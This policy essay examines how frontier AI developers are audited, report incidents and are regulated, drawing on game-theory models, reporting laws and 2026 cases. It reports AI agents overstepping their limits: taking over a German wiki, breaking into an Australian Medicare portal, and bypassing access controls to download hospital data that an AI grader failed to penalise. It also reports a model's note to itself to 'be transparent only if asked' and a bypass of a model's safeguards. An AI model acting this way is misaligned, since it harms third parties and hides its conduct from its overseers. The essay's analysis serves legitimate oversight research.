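The main defence of using auditors with ties to AI developers is that few other people could do the work. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to judging what models can do. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, complained that many evaluations focus on performance and omit important matters, such as how often a model creates security flaws. A rule that excluded everyone with friends at a frontier developer might leave auditors who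 were independent but did not know what to test for.

Larger firms could bring in new people, but they have interests of their own. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. It also says that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. Accenture is big enough to survive without Anthropic, but it helps other businesses adopt AI, and a critical report could harm both that consulting work and a valuable partnership. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

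METR's conduct since Gyges wrote his article counts somewhat against his argument. It publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early warning threshold and disclosed how much evidence the company had withheld, and a captured auditor would probably have done neither. But Gyges is right that Anthropic can end the arrangement. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this influenced the design of the assessment, including a "silent exit option" for participants.

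This dependence seems a more serious problem than the friendships, because it would affect any auditor that needed a developer's permission, even one whose staff knew nobody there. The Gujarat experiment suggests that it can be reduced. The same auditors became more honest when plants could no longer choose or dismiss them, although Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who doubt that auditors can stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The experiment did not test the effect of marriages or shared beliefs, so AI auditors would still need to disclose personal conflicts and sometimes step aside.

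### Developer-chosen, assigned and government auditors

| Auditor | Cost | Independence | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the developer | Donors or the developer pay; negotiating access takes time | Weak if the developer can end access or future work | Can be high, because developers can invite specialists and show them a great deal |
| Assigned from an approved list | A central fund pays; back-checks cost extra | Stronger, because the developer cannot choose or dismiss the auditor | Depends on how many qualified auditors are on the list |
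| Government | Taxpayers or a levy on developers pay | Does not need the developer's business, but may face political pressure or want the model for itself | Officials can have legal powers, but must compete with developers for skilled staff |

The cost of the work itself need not be a serious obstacle. METR's assessment at Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks (2.5 × 11). Repeating it every year at all nine developers that the Future of Life Institute graded would take roughly 250 person-weeks, or five to six full-time staff. This would cover only one question, and assessments at less cooperative companies would take longer. Even so, METR (2025) estimated that each of its main areas of work, including company risk assessments, could use about $5 million in 2026, far less than developers spend.

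Deep access also makes each auditor a possible target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, although it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. An assigned auditor who moved between rival developers would carry several companies' secrets. This is a reason to have a few well-protected auditing bodies, which conflicts with the wish for many auditors to choose from.

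A central fund like Gujarat's would be fairly easy to copy. The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes that AI companies finance a separate nonprofit to fund and certify evaluators. It also proposes that Congress authorise a self-regulatory organisation with power to set and enforce standards. The companies would still supply the money, but no company could punish an auditor by withholding a fee. But a fund would not guarantee access. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes writing both auditing and embedded evaluators into law, which could remove the developer's power to send them away.

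Developers have less power over government auditors, but that does not make the auditors' work easier for the public to check. The same article says the White House has refused to disclose much about its voluntary process for evaluating advanced models, so even the developers struggle to judge how rigorous it is. A government could instead guarantee access and assign outside specialists to do most of the inspection, while its own technical staff repeat a sample of their work. Because few groups are qualified, random assignment would often send the same people back to the same developer, but they would know that the developer had not chosen them and could not dismiss them.

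## What developers and their staff disclose under suspicion

Even an auditor whom the developer cannot dismiss depends on the developer for facts. The company keeps the records, and its employees know which ones matter. Distrust can make more of these facts available, because outsiders demand reports and look for what the reports omit. It can also make fewer available if people who report problems suffer for it.

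### When reporting pays

Suppose a developer discovers that one of its agents has broken into a stranger's computer, and nobody outside the company knows. Reporting the break-in costs R in bad publicity, lawsuits and new restrictions. If the developer stays silent, outsiders find out anyway with probability p, and exposure costs H. A company that cares only about these costs will report when R is less than p × H, or:

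p > R / H

Suppose a company suffers 4 units of harm if it reports a problem and 10 if it is caught hiding it. Reporting is then the better choice when the chance of exposure is above 40%. Journalists and whistleblowers raise that chance, and penalties for concealment raise the harm of being caught, so both encourage disclosure. But if public anger at honest reports raises the harm from reporting to 8, the chance of exposure has to be above 80%. Under blanket distrust, a company that confesses fares as badly as one that gets caught, so confessing is never better than staying silent.

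A company can also avoid deciding whether to disclose incidents by not looking for them. A duty to report known incidents gives it a reason to search its logs less carefully, unless the law also requires monitoring.

### Legal duties to report

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that make frontier developers report incidents. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also lists Illinois among the American states with such laws.

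| Law | Status in December 2026 | Deadline for reporting an incident | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

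SB 53 applies most strictly to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety plan, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Incident reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public records requests. That confidentiality lowers R, but it also keeps the public from checking how the state responds.

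The law's main weakness is its definition of an incident. A developer's loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face breach. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the breach fell outside the law and that its sponsor, Scott Wiener, considers the narrow scope a mistake. OpenAI had opposed the law, SB 53, but wanted a stronger version by August, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). A company that has been through a scandal has a selfish reason to want its rivals under the same duty, but the duty may still be useful.

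The European code has a similar gap. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki and used it as a message board. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the code sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that the takeover does not clearly count as either.

Published plans give outsiders something to compare a developer's conduct with. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said in September that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to in its plan, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). But a company that gets into trouble over a detailed promise may write a vaguer one next time, and SB 53 lets it change the plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons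 within 30 days. A $1 million fine is also small, at 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold and far less for the leading developers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) treats the law as unfinished, with much depending on how California implements it.

### Whom whistleblower laws protect

An employee may know about an incident that the company has decided not to report. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing some employees for disclosing a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act, and it requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, describes how late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The final text covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. This part of the law does not protect contractors,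 or an engineer on another team who discovers a problem.

The law also limits whom the employee may tell. Permitted recipients include the state attorney general, federal authorities, and the employee's own managers and colleagues with authority to fix the problem, but not journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. The EU's general whistleblower rules, which have applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, cover a wider range of workers, including contractors and trainees as well as employees.

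### The press as a regulator

Journalists can report a company's conduct even if it doesn't meet a legal definition. In 2024, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI's contracts stopped departing employees from criticising the company, and OpenAI removed the clauses after the coverage. Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) cite this case in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* and use game theory to ask whether news coverage could make developers behave safely without government regulation.

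As in the model by Bashir and colleagues, developers supply either safe or unsafe AI. Some users always adopt it and some never do. Others follow one of two news outlets. The careful outlet costs them a little and judges a developer correctly with probability q, while the careless one is free and no better than chance. In one set of simulations, a developer earns 0.4 when a user adopts its product, safety costs it 0.1, and q is 90%. If every user followed the careful outlet, a safe developer would earn (0.9 × 0.4) − 0.1 = 0.26 and an unsafe one 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. Safety would pay as long as the careful outlet was right more than 62.5% of the time.

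Keeping readers is difficult in the same simulations, where users gain 0.4 from safe AI, lose 0.8 from unsafe AI and pay 0.05 for careful news. Once more than about 88% of developers are safe, a user does better by skipping the news and adopting everything. Readers then gradually stop following the news until unsafe developers return, the same cycle that Bashir and colleagues found.

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than a million starting mixtures of strategies, and 38.6% of them became stuck in a state where every developer was unsafe and nobody adopted AI. Small populations whose members occasionally tried a new strategy at random did escape this state, so the figure is not a forecast. The model also leaves out biased outlets and any harm to people other than users. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025) conclude from a related model, in *Media and responsible AI governance*,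 that good governance depends partly on the costs and rewards of high-quality commentary. This fits a world where investigations cost much more to produce than opinions.

### OpenAI's 19 published cases

In the German wiki case, the press increased disclosure, though not through the mechanism in the model. The site had received about 20 edits in ten years before OpenAI's agents arrived. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts there, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). They published their findings on September 4, the same day as Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026). The Next Web, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks.

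OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. By September 17 it had published the framework and six cases (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In one case, a model in training left notes for its future self that included the instruction "Be transparent only if asked." By October 16 the total had reached 19 cases.

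OpenAI made its promise in response to the wiki story, so the timing is good evidence that exposure caused the disclosures. Few customers seem to have been involved. The wiki's owners were bystanders, and the pressure on OpenAI came through its reputation with officials, researchers and its own staff. The company had learned that p in the formula was higher than it thought.

The count of 19 is weak evidence of how often agents misbehave, because the framework is voluntary and OpenAI can leave cases out. The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* argues that the company had a habit of publishing categories of risk while withholding specific incidents. The new reports are more useful because they include details other developers can act on. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, describes an agent that got around the access controls on a government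 website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The AI model that OpenAI used to grade the agent's work did not consistently mark this behaviour as wrong, so training may have rewarded it. Any developer that uses automated graders can check for the same fault.

OpenAI says it has since cut models off from the live internet during training and testing, and extended its monitoring. Nobody outside the company has yet shown that these safeguards reduced the number of incidents. Most of the 19 cases dated from May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. A fall in reported cases after June could therefore mean that the safeguards worked, or that the company had not yet found later incidents.

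### The Medicare breach

Another OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, after someone asked it to research medical spending. The government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to parliament, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct what happened next.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the previous event |
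|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | |
| August 12, at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 29 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of it | 9 |

Each delay calls for a different remedy. OpenAI apparently did not know about the breach for the first 54 days, so better monitoring would have helped, but a reporting duty would not have. It found the breach in a review of billions of past agent runs, a kind of search that a company afraid of its own findings might not order. A reporting deadline could have shortened the next 29 days. If a 15-day limit like California's had applied from August 12, Australia would have heard by August 27, two weeks sooner. The last nine days of delay occurred within the government.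 OpenAI had written to an inbox meant for security tips from the public, where the message sat unread for almost 36 hours. Staff then spent several days confirming the fault before the news reached the government's leaders.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He also raised it in a speech to the United Nations and complained to Sam Altman directly (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). Much of Albanese's anger was about the delay, which gives companies a reason to report sooner. A cautious lawyer at another developer might still conclude that it is safer never to email such a report, but anger at delay would discourage reporting only if a prompt report had met the same reception.

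California's response is more worrying for candour. In November, the state's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, accusing it of deceptive safety claims and calling it a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). The suit relies on the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, which do not require anyone to have been injured. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites OpenAI's own account of how late it realised what had happened as evidence of "alarming gaps" in the company's monitoring.

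If the allegations are true, the state has good reason to sue, and a company should not be able to escape liability by confessing. But the suit still raises R for the next developer that considers publishing a frank account of an accident. Courts and legislatures could soften this effect by reducing penalties for developers that report promptly and completely. OpenAI published 13 further cases in the month after its first six, so criticism had not stopped its disclosures by mid-October, before the lawsuit.

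### The hidden costs of control

Control can also make people less willing to help, even when they have no punishment to fear. Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested this with students in Zurich in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). Each "agent" had 120 points and could give some to a "principal", who received double the amount. The principal could first set a minimum or leave the agent free to choose. A selfish agent would give exactly the minimum if there was one and nothing otherwise, so a principal who expected selfishness would always set one.

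| Minimum the principal could impose | Average given when controlled | Average given when free |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.2 | 25.1 |
| 10 | 17.5 | 23.0 |
| 20 | 25.4 | 26.7 |

Control lowered the average contribution in each case, although the difference almost vanished at the highest minimum. Many agents who gave less said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust. Agents gave more when the experimenters imposed the minimum than when a principal chose it.

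Later experiments found a weaker effect. *Hidden Costs of Control: Four Repetitions and an Extension* (Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner, 2012) repeated the two lower minimums with 476 participants. Some agents still held back, but usually not enough to cancel the benefit of the minimum. *Legitimacy of Control* (Schnedler and Vadovic, 2011) found smaller hidden costs when the control did not single out one agent, or when it protected the principal's own property.

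For AI, these results favour general rules over suspicion directed at one company. A law that makes every large developer report incidents singles nobody out, whereas a special demand on one company might provoke it into disclosing only the minimum. But the comparison is loose, because the experiments measured generosity between anonymous students, not honesty, and a company's response depends more on legal advice than on feelings. Control also does not always reduce honesty: in the Gujarat audits, random back-checks made auditors more truthful. The experiments probably apply better to a developer's employees, who often decide for themselves how much to volunteer to an inspector.

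### Trust in Australian nursing homes

John Braithwaite and the sociologist Toni Makkai found support for a similar view in real inspections of Australian nursing homes. In *Trust and Compliance* (1994), they report that compliance improved more where directors felt that inspectors had treated them as trustworthy. They interviewed the directors of 410 homes in the late 1980s and early 1990s, after government teams had checked the homes against 31 standards of care, and compared the results with those of the next inspection, one to two years later.

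Inspectors could show this kind of trust without being lenient. In a companion article, *Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards* (1994), Makkai and Braithwaite found that inspectors who clearly disapproved of failures but treated staff with respect got better results than those who stigmatised staff or those who were merely tolerant.

Trusting inspectors were not assigned to homes at random, so inspectors may have trusted directors who were already about to improve. The inspection teams also rated compliance themselves, and a friendly team could have rated generously. A nursing home is also easier to understand than an AI company. An inspector can walk through the wards, talk to residents and check whether the staff's account is true, so initially believing the staff is much less risky.

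### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose its specific reasons.

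Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their account in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They say that Korbak tried to follow policies that the company was still writing during the investigation. Korbak said separately that OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and he said that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni discussed limits on hard-to-monitor AI with people at other companies, but he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from what he shared. The letter also says that Wang had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting, asked for the access to end when she no longer needed it, and reported within minutes that she had accidentally opened a sensitive message. All three deny leaking information to the press.

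Outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI has legitimate secrets, and an employee who reveals a training method could help a less careful rival. An employer may also have good reasons not to publish evidence about former staff. But OpenAI has not explained which conversations with METR would have been acceptable, and that matters whatever the truth about these three people. Korbak and colleagues write that if normal conduct last month is grounds for dismissal now, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". Employees who don't know what is allowed will probably avoid even acceptable disclosures, so outside auditors will learn less.

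The letter is weak evidence that this has already happened, since it comes from former employees with a grievance. OpenAI also did not stop working with outside evaluators, which the three had feared it might do. It signed new agreements with METR and others in November, though Apollo's terms restrict what Apollo may publish from conversations with staff.

If Korbak's account is correct, California's whistleblower protection would probably not have helped him, because the law does not list METR as a recipient of protected reports and he says he was doing his job rather than reporting a violation. The three ask OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. This would take little effort and would also protect the company's secrets. A law could go further and forbid developers to punish staff for truthfully answering an authorised auditor's questions.

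### Responsive regulation

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite propose combining cooperation with the threat of punishment. A regulator begins with persuasion and moves to harsher measures only if the company fails to respond. They draw the levels of enforcement as a pyramid because most cases should end at the bottom. The right-hand column below shows how the levels might apply to AI.

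| Level, from the bottom | Possible measure for a frontier developer |
|---|---|
| Persuasion | Discuss an incident privately and agree on a repair |
| Warning letter | Set a deadline and require proof of the repair |
| Civil penalty | Fine the company for missing the deadline or hiding an incident |
| Criminal penalty | Prosecute managers who lie to inspectors |
| Suspension of licence | Halt a training run or withdraw a model for a time |
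| Loss of licence | Bar the company from training frontier models |

A regulator needs both persuasion and the threat of severe penalties, because the threat makes the persuasion credible. It must also be willing to ease penalties when a company improves, or the company has no reason to improve. This applies conditional checking to punishment. To know whether the company has responded, the regulator needs inspectors, whistleblowers or journalists who do not depend on the company's word.

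California has only part of the enforcement pyramid. SB 53 provides for confidential reports at the bottom and fines of up to $1 million above them, but nothing in the act itself lets the state suspend a developer's work. The attorney general has sued for an injunction, which could be much more severe, but lawsuits are slow and their outcomes are hard to predict. A company that faces a trivial fine and a remote chance of a very harsh order may reasonably ignore the fine and risk the order.

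A more basic problem is that the pyramid allows some early failures. A regulator learns which companies deserve leniency from how they behave after a violation, which is too late if the first violation kills thousands of people. Robert Baldwin and Julia Black made this objection in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008), arguing that a regulator facing potentially catastrophic risks may have to go straight to the higher levels.

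One answer is for the regulator to base its initial level of oversight on the hazard. A developer whose model gives bad restaurant advice can start with the lightest oversight, while a model able to break into hospital computer systems should face mandatory inspection before anyone uses it, even inside the company. The regulator can also escalate on warning signs instead of waiting for harm. A rule requiring a check after signs like those OpenAI's staff noticed in May might have closed the gap before July. But the regulator would still depend on candid staff to report such signs, as aviation's confidential reporting systems do.

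Regulators therefore have to be able to go easy on a developer for reporting a danger without tolerating the danger itself. A developer that promptly reports an escaped agent could avoid a fine and still have to stop the test until an inspector confirms that the agent cannot get out again. Having to stop could also deter reporting, and for a company in a close race it may be a stronger deterrent than any fine. To keep reporting worthwhile, the penalty for hiding an escape would have to be harsher than the stoppage, and the chance of discovery high enough for the company to take seriously.

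## When the regulator is distrusted too

A regulator that can halt a test and decide which confessions earn leniency also needs oversight. In Hardin's account, trust concerns a particular party in a particular matter, so a good reason to distrust OpenAI about containing its agents is no reason to trust the US Commerce Department about anything. Regulatory capture can leave a public body serving the companies it regulates, and its officials can also exercise arbitrary power by using powers meant for safety for other purposes.

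### Capture and arbitrary power

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A rule that keeps out rivals might be worth millions of dollars to each established company but cost each customer only a few dollars, so the companies lobby over every detail while the customers hardly notice. The US Interstate Commerce Commission, for example, used licences for decades to keep new trucking companies out of the market. Capture can happen without bribery, because officials may come to see a problem as the companies do when most of their information, and perhaps their next job, comes from those companies.

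A testing requirement could have this effect in AI. If the tests cost $20 million, a company with billions in revenue would barely notice, but a start-up might have to give up. The requirement could still be worthwhile, since it could reduce risk as well as protect established companies. Organised industries also sometimes fail to block rules they oppose. In 1980, Congress opened trucking to competition despite opposition from the established companies.

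Power is arbitrary when officials can use it without having to show that a decision serves its proper purpose. They might withhold approval from a company that criticised the president, or offer it in exchange for military services. Regulatory capture tends to let dangerous models through, while arbitrary power can also block safe ones and lead developers to put their effort into staying in favour. A company whose approval depends on loyalty gains as little from better safeguards as one that faces blanket distrust.

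Measures that stop companies from writing the rules can make it easier for officials to favour some companies over others, and vice versa. Giving officials wide discretion makes it harder for companies to write the rules, but leaves more room for favouritism. Detailed rules limit favouritism, but companies will help write them because they know the technology best.

### A regulator that can save money by doing nothing

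In the model of users and developers by Bashir and colleagues, the penalty for unsafe AI is automatic. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) adds a regulator that decides whether enforcing the rules is worth the expense. The regulator receives 4 in funding whenever a user adopts AI. Enforcement costs it 0.5, and punishing an unsafe developer costs another 0.5. Safety costs the developer 0.5, and punishment costs it 1.5.

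| | Regulator enforces, users adopt | Regulator does not enforce, users adopt anyway | Regulator does not enforce, users refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | Regulator earns 3.5 | Regulator earns 4 | Regulator earns 0 |
| Developer is unsafe | Regulator earns 3 | Regulator earns 4 | Regulator earns 0 |

If users adopt AI whatever the regulator does, the regulator always earns more by not enforcing the rules. Harsher punishments for developers then make no difference, because nobody imposes them.

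The government could reward the regulator for catching unsafe developers. In some of the simulations, the reward exceeded the cost of punishment by 1.5. When all users adopt AI, regulators gain from enforcing only while more than a third of developers are unsafe (0.5/1.5). Once the share falls below that, regulators stop enforcing and unsafe developers return, much as in the inspection game.

If users check the regulator's record and refuse AI when the record is bad, a regulator that does not enforce earns nothing. When developers are safe, a regulator does better by enforcing as long as more than one user in eight (0.5/4) will adopt AI under a good regulator. The threshold is higher for developers, who do better by being safe only if the share of such users, multiplied by the share of regulators that enforce, is above one third (0.5/1.5).

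Conditional trust produces safe development only if enforcement is affordable. When enforcement costs 5, a regulator with safe developers earns 4 − 5 = −1 by enforcing and zero by doing nothing, so it prefers to do nothing. Alalawi and colleagues recommend that governments build up their own testing capacity and subsidise promising evaluators, since testing frontier models requires expensive computers and scarce staff.

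The good result depends on users being able to see the regulator's record, and on the regulator losing money when they stop trusting it. But a federal agency gets its budget from Congress, not from users, and Americans have been using chatbots more without trusting them more. Funding a regulator according to how many people use AI would also give it a reason to promote the industry, which is a form of capture.

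Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, had language models play the user, the developer and the regulator in the same game. In single-round games, users who trusted conditionally made OpenAI's GPT-4o agents more trusting and more compliant, even when regulation was expensive. With Mistral Large, the same condition led users to refuse AI, developers to make it unsafe and regulators not to enforce the rules. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o's developers and regulators started out cooperative and became less so, while cooperation among Mistral's agents fell at first and later recovered.

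Because the results reverse depending on which model is used, they are weak evidence of how human regulators behave. Buscemi and colleagues suspect that the agents partly repeat attitudes from their training data. The experiment is more useful as a warning against letting such agents make regulatory decisions.

### Paying regulators for catches or for vigilance

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, model a system in which the government sets safety targets and AI companies must hire licensed private regulators to show that they meet them. A careful regulator spends 1 unit more than a careless one and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while a careless regulator never does. The government cannot directly see which kind it is paying, so it has to judge regulators by their results.

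Under a bounty, the government pays a regulator 1.2 for catching unsafe conduct. Under what Bova and colleagues call vigilant incentives, it gives every regulator 1.2 and takes the money back from any that miss unsafe conduct. The table shows what each regulator earns.

| What AI companies do | Bounty, careful | Bounty, careless | Vigilant, careful | Vigilant, careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always develop safely | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
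| Always develop unsafely | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Develop safely only under a careful regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row matters most, because it describes companies that watch how hard the regulator is working. A careful regulator makes them behave, so it finds no violations and collects no bounty, however large the bounty is. Under vigilant incentives, the careful regulator keeps its 1.2, which leaves 0.2 after costs, while a careless one loses the 1.2.

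Vigilant incentives work against these companies if the payment g satisfies:

g > d / (1 − q²)

Here d is the extra cost of being careful and q is the careless regulator's chance of catching an unsafe company. The chance is squared because two companies compete and the regulator has to catch both to keep its money. With d at 1 and q at zero, any payment above 1 is enough. If a careless regulator could catch half of the unsafe companies, the payment would have to exceed 1/(1 − 0.25), or about 1.33.

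This seems to contradict the inspection game, where a larger reward for catching violations reduced them. The two models differ in timing. In the inspection game, the developer chooses without knowing whether an inspector is coming, so some violations always remain to be caught. Frontier developers can often tell how capable their examiners are, so the assumption of Bova and colleagues is more realistic for the quality of testing than for surprise inspections.

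Vigilant incentives also have weaknesses. If companies are always safe, a careless regulator earns 1.2 and a careful one only 0.2, so regulators may grow complacent until unsafe conduct returns. More importantly, someone has to discover what the regulator missed. The back-checks in Gujarat did this for pollution, but the risk from an AI model is harder to measure. If an untrustworthy government does the checking, it could take money from an honest regulator for reaching an unwelcome conclusion.

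### Voluntary review and withdrawn models

The United States gave the subject a real case in the summer of 2026.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2 | President Trump signs an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department restricts foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disables both for everyone |
| June 26 | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request |
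| June 30 | The Commerce Department lifts its restrictions, and Fable 5 returns the next day |
| July 8 | Axios reports that the administration has approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6 |
| Early August | The administration completes its framework for reviewing models but does not publish it |

Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to create a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency uses the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom they choose together with the government. The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

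Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals, to bar all foreign nationals from accessing the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the department's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic saw no way to comply except by switching the models off for all customers.

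### The case for caution

Models that find software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* says the order is meant to let defenders fix critical flaws before adversaries exploit them, though finding flaws is often easier than getting everyone to install the fixes. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accepts that early review could reveal dangers sooner.

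Anthropic later said the government acted in June after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to MLex (2026). Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the restrictions lasted 18 days and ended after Anthropic added safeguards. If the danger was real, it was reasonable to impose a fast, reversible restriction rather than wait for Congress.

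Anthropic disputes that there was much danger. It said the method uncovered a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a bypass. It also said that applying this standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the government has not published the evidence others would need to judge it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much risk there was to reduce, which makes the added safeguards weak evidence of a safety gain.

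### The case that it was licensing without law

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that the review is "voluntary" in name only. The president can in effect set the standard a model must meet and decide who gets it early and when the public gets it, although Congress passed no law giving him that power. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. Stratfor's *Laissez-Faire Licensing* reports that OpenAI said such a process should not become the "long-term default".

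*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, also calls the order a de facto licensing regime, so the complaint does not come only from the president's opponents. Conner, whose organisation is progressive, concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He objects that nobody can check the power, which would let a president give one political party early access to a model before an election, or delay a company that competes with one the president's family had invested in.

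The legal basis for the June letter looks weak. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog notes that the department cited a rule about military-intelligence users from specified countries, including Russia and China, but restricted nearly all foreigners. The department did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. It also cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology, which seems a better fit.

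A separate dispute gives more direct evidence of arbitrary power. After Anthropic resisted the Pentagon's terms for using its models, the government tried to treat the company as a military supply-chain security risk. The *Anthropic v. DOW summary judgment order* (2026) concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising the government, and had no articulable basis for believing it would sabotage its model. The court pointed out that the Pentagon continued negotiating a contract with the company despite the alleged risk of sabotage.

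That ruling does not prove that the export controls were also retaliation. If they were, officials would probably have restricted Anthropic and left its rivals alone. The government left GPT-5.5 on the market, which fits retaliation if Anthropic is right about what that model could do. But it also held back GPT-5.6, which better fits a general worry about hacking. Anthropic itself called the June order a misunderstanding.

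The evidence of capture is weaker. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework, and that companies not invited to the White House's August meetings did not know what it contained. Knowing the rules when rivals do not is an advantage. Just Security suggests that the order could strengthen both the industry and the White House. But two of the three companies consulted had just had their best models withdrawn or delayed, which is evidence against capture.

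The government may well have been right to act in June, but it acted in a way that leaves the public unable to tell. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that by October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conditional trust in a regulator, which produced the good result in the model by Alalawi and colleagues, is impossible when the regulator's record is secret.

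### Checks on the overseer and what they cost in time

Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". This process would take longer than sending a letter, though some parts of it would add almost no delay.

Publishing its reasons is the easiest step for an agency to take. If it has enough evidence to withdraw a model, it can give that evidence to the developer the same day. With the restriction already in force, it can publish a summary a week or two later, leaving out anything that would help an attacker. Publishing general rules in advance takes longer, because American agencies usually have to invite and answer public comments, which can take a year or more. But the existing framework is already written, so most of it could be published immediately. Fortune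 (2026) reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to withhold it "baffling".

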